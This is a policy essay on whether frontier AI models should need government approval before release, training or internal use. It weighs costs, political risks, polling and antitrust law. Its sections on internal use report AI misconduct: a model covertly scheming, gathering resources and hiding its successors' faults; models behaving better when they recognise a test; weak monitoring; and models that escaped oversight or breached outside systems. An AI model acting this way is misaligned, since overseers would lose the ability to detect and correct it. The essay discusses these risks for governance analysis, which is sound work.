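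A deadline helps only if the agency has enough people to meet it. In May the Institute for Progress, a think tank, put CAISI's funds for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan. It estimates the total cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for at most about 43 technical employees, with nothing left for computers, managers or outside experts.

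The number of models to review depends on the law's definitions. Khan counted about five frontier developers. If each released a covered model every 60 days, there would be about 30 reviews a year, or two or three at a time if each took 30 days. CAISI would have $500,000 per model if it did nothing else, but it also has to write standards, study foreign models and advise the rest of the government. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, so it may be able to do 30 reviews a year, but a decision that has to survive an appeal takes more work than an evaluation that only informs people.

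Estimates of the funding CAISI needs vary. The Institute for Progress estimates that $26 million a year would pay for basic evaluations and $84 million for everything the administration has asked CAISI to do. The White House had requested $27 million for 2027 before Mythos Preview appeared. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre with high-security computing, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

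Even the higher figures could be too low. The Institute for Progress expects the government to build most of its tests early and use them for many years without major changes. That looks optimistic, because many existing tests were already too easy for Mythos Preview, and officials may have to keep inventing harder ones.

More money for CAISI would nonetheless be good value for the industry. If a 30-day delay costs 3% of revenue, each day of delay costs a company of Anthropic's size about $67 million a year. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would cost about as much as one day of delay for that one company. Developers could fund the increase through fees, as drug companies do at the FDA, although an agency that depends on fees may become too eager to please the companies that pay them.

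### Political interference

Castro's other main objection is that technical decisions become political once a company needs permission. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, for example, would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all commercial use of the company's frontier models. Developers who need permission might put more effort into pleasing officials than into improving their products.

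Authorisation powers can also expand. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how China began in 2022 by requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it added security assessments for generative AI, and regulators later began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. Loesel fears that an American authority might likewise move from asking about cyberweapons to asking why a model disagrees with federal policy.

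A narrow law could make this harder. Officials could refuse a model only for catastrophic dangers listed in the law. They would have to apply the same tests to every company and publish their reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way as Fable 5 if someone had reported a similar jailbreak. If decisions were published, a court could compare the two cases. Letting a private verifier decide first would help only if the government could not punish the verifier for an unwelcome decision.

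Appeals would also have to be quick. Nolan reports that in August, six months after the government began acting against Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute, a federal district court ruled that the government's actions were retaliatory. In September a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation. If a developer had to wait six months for a ruling on a refused model, the model might no longer be worth selling even if the developer won. The law could require a hearing within days and let an existing preview continue in the meantime, unless the preview was dangerous.

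Politics would still influence releases if the law did not require authorisation. In the spring the White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic complied, although Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had any legal authority to refuse. The technology policy analyst Neil Chilson, whom Mowshowitz cites, thinks such informal decisions can be even worse than formal regulation because they favour people with connections. Castro's objection is therefore a good reason to limit the government's discretion, but a weaker reason to prefer the arrangements of 2026.

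### Large and small developers

The Abundance Institute, a think tank that opposes pre-approval, warns that requiring it would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, because some application costs are roughly the same for everyone. Suppose an application costs $5 million. That is less than 0.01% of annual revenue for a company earning $16.8 billion a quarter, but 10% for a start-up earning $50 million a year.

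The simplest answer is to exempt small developers whose models are well behind the frontier. But an exemption based on company size would also cover a start-up that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. It would be safer to require authorisation for such a model and have the government pay for most of the testing. Officials could offer every applicant standard tests and publish what evidence they expect, so that newcomers would not need lawyers who used to work at the agency. The secrecy of the August framework made such lawyers more necessary.

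Even if testing were free, a start-up might not survive the wait for authorisation. OpenAI and Anthropic had older models to sell while officials held up their new ones, but a company whose only product was under review might have no revenue. If it spent $20 million a month on staff and computers, a 30-day review would cost it $20 million before it had a customer, and a 90-day review might bankrupt it. The authority could give first-time applicants priority and let them earn money from a supervised preview, but they would still be more exposed to a missed deadline than their established competitors.

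## What a release decision misses: training and internal use

A 30-day wait is a small burden for an established developer, partly because work inside the company continues. While officials review one model, staff can use it to write code and run experiments, and the company can train its successor. Authorisation therefore does not directly address harm that a model causes before anyone outside the company has access to it. How much that matters depends on the kind of harm.

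### Misuse, theft and misbehaviour

Authorisation does most to reduce misuse by outsiders. If officials refuse to authorise a model's release, only the developer's staff can use it, so outsiders can't get its help with a weapon. Officials will still miss some problems. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations, notes that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, despite thorough testing.

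A few of the people who could misuse a model work for its developer. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and that some can change a model's instructions. A malicious employee would therefore have a better tool than any customer. But a developer knows who its employees are and can watch them, which is much harder with millions of customers.

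Authorisation does little to prevent the theft of models, which can happen before release. An authority could refuse to clear models from companies with poor security, and a developer that expected this might improve its security before training. That would help only with models the company meant to sell. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests security rules that apply during training, which could use a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. By Belfield's account, no AI company had reached the third level in 2024. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs or a dishonest employee, but only the top levels are meant to keep out a state's hackers.

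Authorisation also does little about a model that acts against its developer before release. Kwon and Casper list things a company may let an internal model do but would never let a customer's chatbot do, such as read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic considers a misaligned model less likely to cause catastrophic harm in customers' hands than in internal use. If that is right, a release decision covers the smaller part of this danger. The breach of outside systems that OpenAI disclosed in July involved an unreleased research model. An authority that reviewed only releases would have had no power over how the company used that model.

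*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse case, in which a company does AI research with a model that it doesn't know is "scheming", or covertly pursuing its own goals. The model could gain access to more and more of the company's resources. It might also influence the design of its successors, and officials would then be reviewing a model whose faults an earlier one had helped to hide.

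### How much research AI already does

These internal risks matter more as AI does more of the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time.

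Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as three days of research output for each human day. But OpenAI counted running time, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. The agents still used a lot of computing. In August, the median researcher's agents used more than $600 worth a day at list prices, and those of the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000 worth.

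OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents still did very little high-level planning, and over the previous six months more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

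In a follow-up on 18 November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

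It is less clear how much all this speeds up progress. OpenAI warns that the tasks hardest to automate will become a bottleneck, and computing may become one too. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reviewed the question in the summer and found conflicting evidence. Anthropic's own tests suggested that capabilities had been growing faster since Mythos, whereas Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration. In November Epoch reported that Anthropic's latest model had beaten the earlier trend, but one model isn't enough to tell whether automated research was the cause.

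METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, has looked at Anthropic's private data on this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic set itself as an early warning of automated research.

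### The gap between private and public models

Authorisation could also give companies more reason to keep their best models to themselves. A short review widens the gap between private and public models only slightly, by about 1.2 points on Epoch's index in the earlier comparison, but a refusal could widen it much more. If an authority refused a model because it was too good at breaking into computers, the developer couldn't sell it, but its engineers could still use it to build a stronger one. The authority would probably refuse that one too, leaving the public with the last approved model while the company's private models kept improving.

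Companies already have reasons to keep their most capable models for internal use. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable staff, so the company may gain more by using a model that can do their work than by selling it. The leading company could then pull further ahead, and might release less to limit what competitors learn. A release application that costs money and exposes secrets would strengthen these incentives.

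Even without an authorisation law, there is some gap between the models a company uses internally and those it releases. On 15 July, Anthropic's most capable model was Model 2, which only the company was using and which it rated slightly above Mythos 5 overall. Outsiders learned about it a month later from the August risk report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

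IFP worries that a much larger gap could concentrate economic power in one company, or give it a big advantage in hacking or persuasion. Outsiders would also have little warning. Software makers can't use a private model to fix their products, and academics can't study its flaws.

But releasing a model also has dangers. The developer can spend the revenue on more training. Competitors can train their own models on the released model's answers, a practice that IFP wants several US agencies to help companies resist. They also see what is possible and hurry to match it. Holding a model back can therefore slow other companies down even if its developer keeps going. Hurrying can also make companies careless. CFG gives the example of Uber, whose self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018 after engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they feared the car would look overcautious beside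 rivals' cars.

Both effects are small for a review of a few weeks. If refusals last for months, the gap is probably the bigger worry. Competitors would keep racing for the private advantages of a stronger model, and the authority could not limit how far the leader got ahead. Conditional approval would help, for example by letting software makers use a model that is too dangerous for general sale. Knowing the size of the gap would also help. IFP wants companies to publish how test results differ between their internal and public models, but opposes a law requiring it.

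### What a reviewer can see

An authority can test a finished model, but to judge how safely a company uses AI internally, it has to rely much more on what the company tells it. METR's review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report shows this limitation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. They based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

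METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. It put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. The conclusion is therefore a poor guide to later models, which the company is trying to make more capable. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

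The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could not tell what examining the monitoring system directly would have added.

More access would not remove every doubt. A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own assessment, along with the possibility that abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow. An authority's tests before release would have the same limitations. With access inside the company, however, the authority could also examine what a model does during ordinary work, when there are fewer signs of a test.

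METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that regular assessments of a whole company look more promising for this risk than an assessment of each model at its public release. On 15 October, Anthropic went further and began giving six METR staff office space, company computers and almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have. According to 春夏冬 (2026), a Japanese news editor, Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish.

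Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that such an arrangement would not amount to oversight. METR is small, some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR's blunt conclusions in October are some evidence that these friendships have not stopped it from speaking out. Anthropic's power to withdraw access is a more serious problem, which only a law giving assessors a legal right of access could fix.

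### Reporting on internal use

Legislators could extend authorisation beyond release in several ways, and the lightest is to make companies report how they use their own models. California already does this under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. Large developers must publish a plan that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must review their risk assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. They must also send the state a confidential summary of the internal risks every quarter. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

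Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses in SB 53. It does not define extensive use, so a company can argue that its engineers are still only testing a model. The state receives summaries without the underlying data and has no independent way to check them. Companies decide which changes to a model are big enough to disclose. Much can also change between quarterly summaries. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose steadily from February to August, it went up by about 12 percentage points between one summary and the next.

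New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same rules on internal use, but allows only 72 hours to report most incidents and requires large developers to register with the state. IFP notes that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July breach. OpenAI told the public anyway, but another company might not.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step meant to produce evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and then checks their claims. So far the checking is the weaker part, and Singer and colleagues want California to build up its outside evaluators, make sure it learns of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Companies' own documents can also be vague. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin of Encode that the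 "frontier compliance framework" Anthropic wrote to supplement its main safety policy has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei replied that the company needs the flexibility.

The European Union's rules probably cover internal use too, but nobody has tested this. Under the EU's AI Act, a company puts an AI system into service if it supplies the system for its own use, and a model inside such a system counts as being on the market. The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not apply to a company that uses AI to develop commercial models. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, requires signatories to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. But they must give regulators a detailed report on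 a model only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mostly get a general description of the company's safety procedures.

Congress is considering similar duties. The FRONTIER Act would require regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. IFP explains that the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a developer to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research. Officials would then know about the model before anyone applied to release it.

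Almost all of the argument that the burden is low still holds for this extension. Companies would not have to wait for anyone, and they already collect most of the information. The main burdens are staff time and the risk that a secret leaks from a government office. Fuller reports, with test data and a right for officials to check it on site, would be more burdensome but still wouldn't slow research. But if officials learn from a report that a company has given an untrustworthy model access to its training systems, they need a separate power to make the company stop.

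### Approval before a large training run

Belfield describes how a duty to report training runs could gradually become a system in which the government can forbid them. At first, a company would only have to notify the government before a run that exceeded some threshold of computing power. Later, it would also have to submit a safety case explaining what abilities it expected the model to have and how it would test the model and protect the weights. Eventually, it would need a regulator's approval to begin the run, as with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Deciding whether to release the finished model would be a separate step.

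To catch secret runs, auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres. One idea is to send randomly chosen chips a mathematical puzzle. A chip that doesn't solve it in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was doing. A company that refused to take part could lose the right to buy large numbers of advanced chips.

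Approval before training would come early enough to help prevent theft and catch models that misbehave during training, because the regulator could require good security and monitoring before the model existed. CFG likewise wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build, because a dangerous model kept off the market still exists inside the company. But the regulator would have to judge a model nobody has trained yet. Belfield also assumes that progress will continue to depend mainly on larger training runs, whereas much of the recent gain has come from training done after those runs.

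Approval of training runs might cost companies no more money than a review before release. Suppose a run costs $1 billion and takes 100 days, or $10 million a day. If the chips stood idle during a 30-day review, the company would lose $300 million. But it could file its plan while still preparing data, and use the chips for other work during the review. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that this is realistic. When new security rules restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, the computing devoted to models of that class fell by 59% within a week, but other models used about 85% of the computing this freed. If a company under review reused the same share, its loss would fall to $45 million, though the substitute work might be worth less. The company would also learn of a refusal before it had spent the $1 billion.

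Authorisation would no longer leave research alone, however, if it covered training runs. Belfield expects each company to start a frontier run once or twice a year. If a developer that starts one every 180 days had to wait another 30 days each time, growth on Epoch's index would fall by a seventh, from 14 points a year to 12. That is much milder than halving growth, and the effect would be smaller still if part of the progress comes from other work. But a regulator that refused every run above a certain size would be capping training compute, and companies would have good reason to oppose the law as a slowdown.

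### Authorisation of internal use

A legislature could also require approval before a company uses a new model internally. This would deal most directly with models that misbehave. Companies have begun to do something similar voluntarily, but an authorisation law would give the final decision to somebody outside the company. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was its first such review, and the August risk report describes a review process for internal use. Stix and colleagues recommend testing models for scheming before internal use, limiting which employees can use them and for what, and having a board oversee these decisions. They also recommend that companies share a system card with selected government agencies before internal use begins.

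The drafter would have to say when internal use begins. A release usually has a date, but as Kwon and Casper explain, a model can move gradually from experiments to everyday work, and the company may retrain it or connect it to new tools every day. The law could instead require approval before a model is given particular permissions. For example, a company could test a model freely in a sealed environment but would need clearance before letting it change the company's main code, start training runs or direct other agents without a person approving each step. Retraining alone would require a new decision only if the model exceeded agreed test scores.

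Authorisation of internal use would be harder to enforce than authorisation of releases because customers wouldn't notice a violation. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. If the company failed to comply, the bill would forbid it only from releasing the model, not from using it internally. Kwon and Casper note that a company could run a powerful internal model for years without being caught, unless an employee reported it. Enforcement would therefore need inspectors inside companies, or at least a register of internal models and strong protection for whistleblowers.

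How much a review of internal use slows a company's research depends on how much the newest model helps with that research. Suppose a company finishes a model every 60 days, each new model makes research 10% faster than the one before, and officials take 30 days to approve it for internal use. The company then spends half its time working with the older model, and its research is about 5% slower than it would be without the wait. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would make research 25% slower. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a review of fixed length slows research more as AI takes over more of the work, which is also when mistakes inside the company become most dangerous.

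So the argument that a review imposes little burden holds for internal use only while AI's contribution to research is modest. Once AI contributes more, a long review has much the same effect as the AI Futures Project's proposed nine-month delay before a model may help with research, which is openly meant to slow progress. OpenAI's shift of computing away from Astra suggests that companies would reduce the effect by using older models, as long as those were nearly as good.

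A less burdensome version would adapt the rule for drug trials, so that a company could give a model new permissions after a few days unless officials objected. A week might be enough if inspectors were already based at the company and had followed the model's training. Officials who had to start from a written application would probably object simply to get more time.

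## Why authorisation may pass where a slowdown would not

Rules on internal use would close many of the gaps in a law that covers only releases, but they could also cost companies research time. A release-only law avoids most of that cost, so its supporters think legislators could pass it sooner than a slowdown. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make a general version of this argument. They think policies that barely burden AI companies are more politically realistic, at least in the short term, than a treaty prohibiting frontier development or a moratorium on building data centres. Applied to authorisation, the argument has five premises:

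1. Opposition to a policy grows with the losses it imposes on organised interests, and authorisation imposes smaller losses than a slowdown.
2. Authorisation leaves a country's position in the AI race with China largely intact.
3. Voters and legislators already know the idea from medicines and aircraft.
4. A release is a public event, so anyone can see whether a developer has complied.
5. A government rule avoids the antitrust trouble that companies face if they agree among themselves to slow down.

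Winter and Bullock would probably not apply their argument this way. They group FDA-style licensing with a ban on AI research as strict regulation that governments should avoid for now. The licence they have in mind would cover development, so it is stricter than a 30-day check before release. Still, people who hear "licensing" may oppose a lenient version as firmly as a strict one.

### Who would lose, and who objects

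The Trump administration is a fair test of whether opposition to a proposal depends on what people stand to lose from it, because the same officials dealt with both kinds of proposal within a few months. They accepted voluntary testing and early government access to new models for up to 30 days, and they held back GPT-5.6 for 13 days. They dropped Kevin Hassett's idea of drug-style licensing after the technology industry and other parts of the White House objected, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS thinks the cut in the early access period from 90 days to 30 was probably a compromise with officials who shared the industry's fears for innovation.

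The administration was much less willing to slow development. In September Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, called for a slower pace and more government oversight. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). Officials accepted the short delay, refused the longer one and rejected the slowdown outright, as the premise predicts.

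But a president could object to a licensing statute however little it cost developers, because it would limit presidential discretion. The statute would set out when officials may refuse a model and would let companies appeal. In the same dispute, Trump took credit for having stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He was willing to stop a model himself, yet his executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

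The companies' own positions fit the premise less well.

| Company | Government approval before release | Slower development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Wants mandatory evaluation, but no government power to "approve or block" | Backs pacing with government help, and proposed shared limits on capability in November |
| Anthropic | Wants outside testing and a power to block dangerous models, which its draft bill gives to a court | Called in June for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and supports legal speed limits but not a pause now |
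| Google | Agreed in May to voluntary testing | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace |
| Meta | Signed the September accord, under which companies oversee themselves | Some employees signed the July statement on pacing |

Google's and Meta's actions don't commit either company to binding authorisation or a binding slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic have said much more, and OpenAI seems friendlier to a slowdown than to a government veto over its products. In its June blueprint, the company rejects the veto but wants democratic processes to decide the pace of AI. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies also backed building the tools for a slowdown, in a statement that Altman said OpenAI had helped to word, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

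One explanation is that the slowdown these companies support is hypothetical. It would apply to all their rivals, and Altman wants the government's help with international coordination. Supporting it commits a company to nothing until the others agree, whereas a veto could stop one company's product next month. A joint slowdown might also benefit the leaders, who would spend less on training and have less to fear from newcomers. Their statements are therefore not good evidence that they would accept a binding limit next year.

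A slowdown would also hurt many people outside these companies. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth is in those shares. Chipmakers, data-centre builders and their investors would lose little if a model launched two weeks late, but a great deal if companies needed fewer chips. Counting their losses makes the premise more convincing.

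Three free-market think tanks, the Center for Data Innovation, the Abundance Institute and the James Madison Institute, oppose mandatory approval, largely because they expect officials to play favourites or expand their powers. Shortening the review wouldn't address either objection. A sponsor who wanted their support, or at least their silence, would have to offer narrow grounds for refusal and quick appeals.

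### The race with China

Trump explained his refusal to slow down by saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Authorisation has an advantage over a slowdown here. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and models in both countries improve by 14 points a year on Epoch's index. If the United States alone halved its rate of progress, its lead would be gone in a year. With a 30-day review, American companies would still be six months ahead internally, and their products' lead would fall to five months but would not keep shrinking.

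Chinese companies that sell to the Chinese public also need their own regulators' approval, whereas no country would be matching an American slowdown.

The advantage depends on short reviews. If officials held back American models for months, customers abroad might turn to Chinese open-weight models, which they could download without permission. Requiring approval for training runs or internal use could also slow American research. But CSIS argues that the American industry needs mass adoption to justify its valuations, and that public distrust threatens that adoption. A credible review could help American companies if it made customers more willing to use their models.

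Even light rules face objections about competition with China. CSIS reports that, in a debate over a voluntary order, some officials thought regulation could threaten the American edge. Voters seem less worried. In a Fox News survey of registered voters, eight in ten wanted careful development, while two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

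### Familiar rules and the polls

The most useful poll is the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), because it covered both policies. The institute, which favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. For each question in the table, voters had to choose one of two options or say they weren't sure.

| Options | All | Democrats | Republicans |
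|---|---|---|---|
| Required review before release, or voluntary review | 65% to 22% | 70% to 19% | 62% to 24% |
| Formal review before wide release, or light-touch oversight | 68% to 20% | 76% to 15% | 64% to 24% |
| Temporary ban on building more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% |
| Mandatory safety measures, or the same temporary ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% |

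Under required review, companies would have to submit their most advanced models for a government safety review, but voters weren't told whether the government could refuse them. The ban would make it illegal to build systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" until research had shown that they would be safe, which is harsher than halving the speed of progress. The mandatory measures include safeguards against bioweapons and against AI evading human control. Voters weren't asked to choose between approval before release and a slowdown.

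The poll gives little evidence that a comparison with medicines increases support for review. When told that new drugs go through a similar process, 68% of respondents chose formal review, while 65% chose required review without any such comparison. The difference is smaller than the margin of error, and the two questions offered different alternatives.

Giving government the power to block a release is also popular. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, while Fable 5 was offline. It found that 80% would let the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk, and 89% would require independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Those figures are probably somewhat inflated, because people tend to agree with a safety measure when nobody mentions its disadvantages. When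 the AI Policy Institute set out both sides, it found only 65% support for a formal review. In an older poll, reported in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73% preferred safety requirements combined with approval by a government board, which is closer to full authorisation, and 7% preferred no regulation.

But voters also like the idea of slowing down. In February, 63% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% that it was advancing too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In a March Ipsos poll, 66% thought AI development needed to slow (summarised in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo*, 2026). Most voters prefer safety rules to a ban, but a majority in both parties would prefer a ban to nothing. Public opinion is therefore not the main obstacle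 to a slowdown.

Legislators' and officials' familiarity with existing approval systems can count against authorisation. Castro cites aircraft certification as a warning because it takes years. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes the disclaimer in the executive order as firmly ruling out "an FDA for AI". Many people in Washington know the FDA mainly for delays.

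### How visible a launch is

Authorisation is easier to enforce than a slowdown because a launch is hard to hide, and this also helps politically. A senator can explain the rule in a sentence, and voters can see for themselves if a company launches without approval.

Visibility can also make officials too cautious. Everyone will know who approved a model that is later used in an attack, but probably nobody will know that a model they refused would have helped researchers find a new medicine. Drug regulators have the same problem. The more models officials refuse, the more the industry has to gain from fighting the law.

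Much of the new demand for regulation also came from events unrelated to a launch. On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate about that summer's incidents, including models that had escaped human oversight. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), the groups complain that neither the public nor lawmakers can see what unreleased models can do. They want mandatory standards and independent evaluation of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". A law that covered only releases would be easier to enforce, but it would not have prevented the July break-in that helped prompt the letter.

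### Antitrust law and the waiver

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can decide alone to improve its products more slowly, but if it agrees with its competitors that they will do the same, it may break the law, even if their motives are good.

Amodei recognised this in his essay of 12 September. He wanted the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for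 several weeks.

On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want triple damages and an order stopping the alleged agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance, and they use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They still have to persuade a court that public statements of support amount to an agreement. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

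The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, and they point out that no agency had compelled the companies to slow down. A company that obeys a statute isn't making a private agreement with its rivals, so a government rule avoids the antitrust problem. This gives companies a reason to prefer legislation to a private pact, but it applies equally to a slowdown mandate and to authorisation.

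The premise matters only if the realistic alternative to authorisation is a voluntary slowdown. The companies would then need an antitrust waiver or at least some official reassurance, and they have had little success in getting either. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The term "moat-digging" implies that they wanted to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned their sincerity in asking for more regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of monopoly, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern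 the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

An antitrust exemption for AI had some support in Congress, where senators tried to attach one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Most experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed an exemption from antitrust law but welcomed government guidance. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes several who suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. One expert doubted that safety could ever justify a loss of competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision. In that case, a society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the court rejected the defence. Another expert preferred that the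 government regulate AI in advance, arguing that developers had already shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public.

Companies can probably do some safety work together under existing law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks they have more room to cooperate than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Sharing a method for testing models is much less risky than agreeing when to release them.

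Informal government approval may not protect companies that make the riskier kind of agreement. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and said that tacit approval from officials would not have protected them. On that reasoning, Trump's support for the September accord wouldn't protect companies that used it to agree on a slower pace. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 is different, because the company was responding to the government and not making a deal with a competitor.

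### What has happened to the bills

It is still unproven that authorisation can pass where a slowdown can't. Congress has passed neither an authorisation law nor a slowdown mandate, and the recent state laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require an official to approve a model.

Authorisation has attracted more legislative work than a slowdown. The bills in Congress did not require approval until December, when Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a "full-on licensing regime" and think it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The other two serious bills they describe are a discussion draft of a SAFE AI Act, by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste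 Maloy, and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

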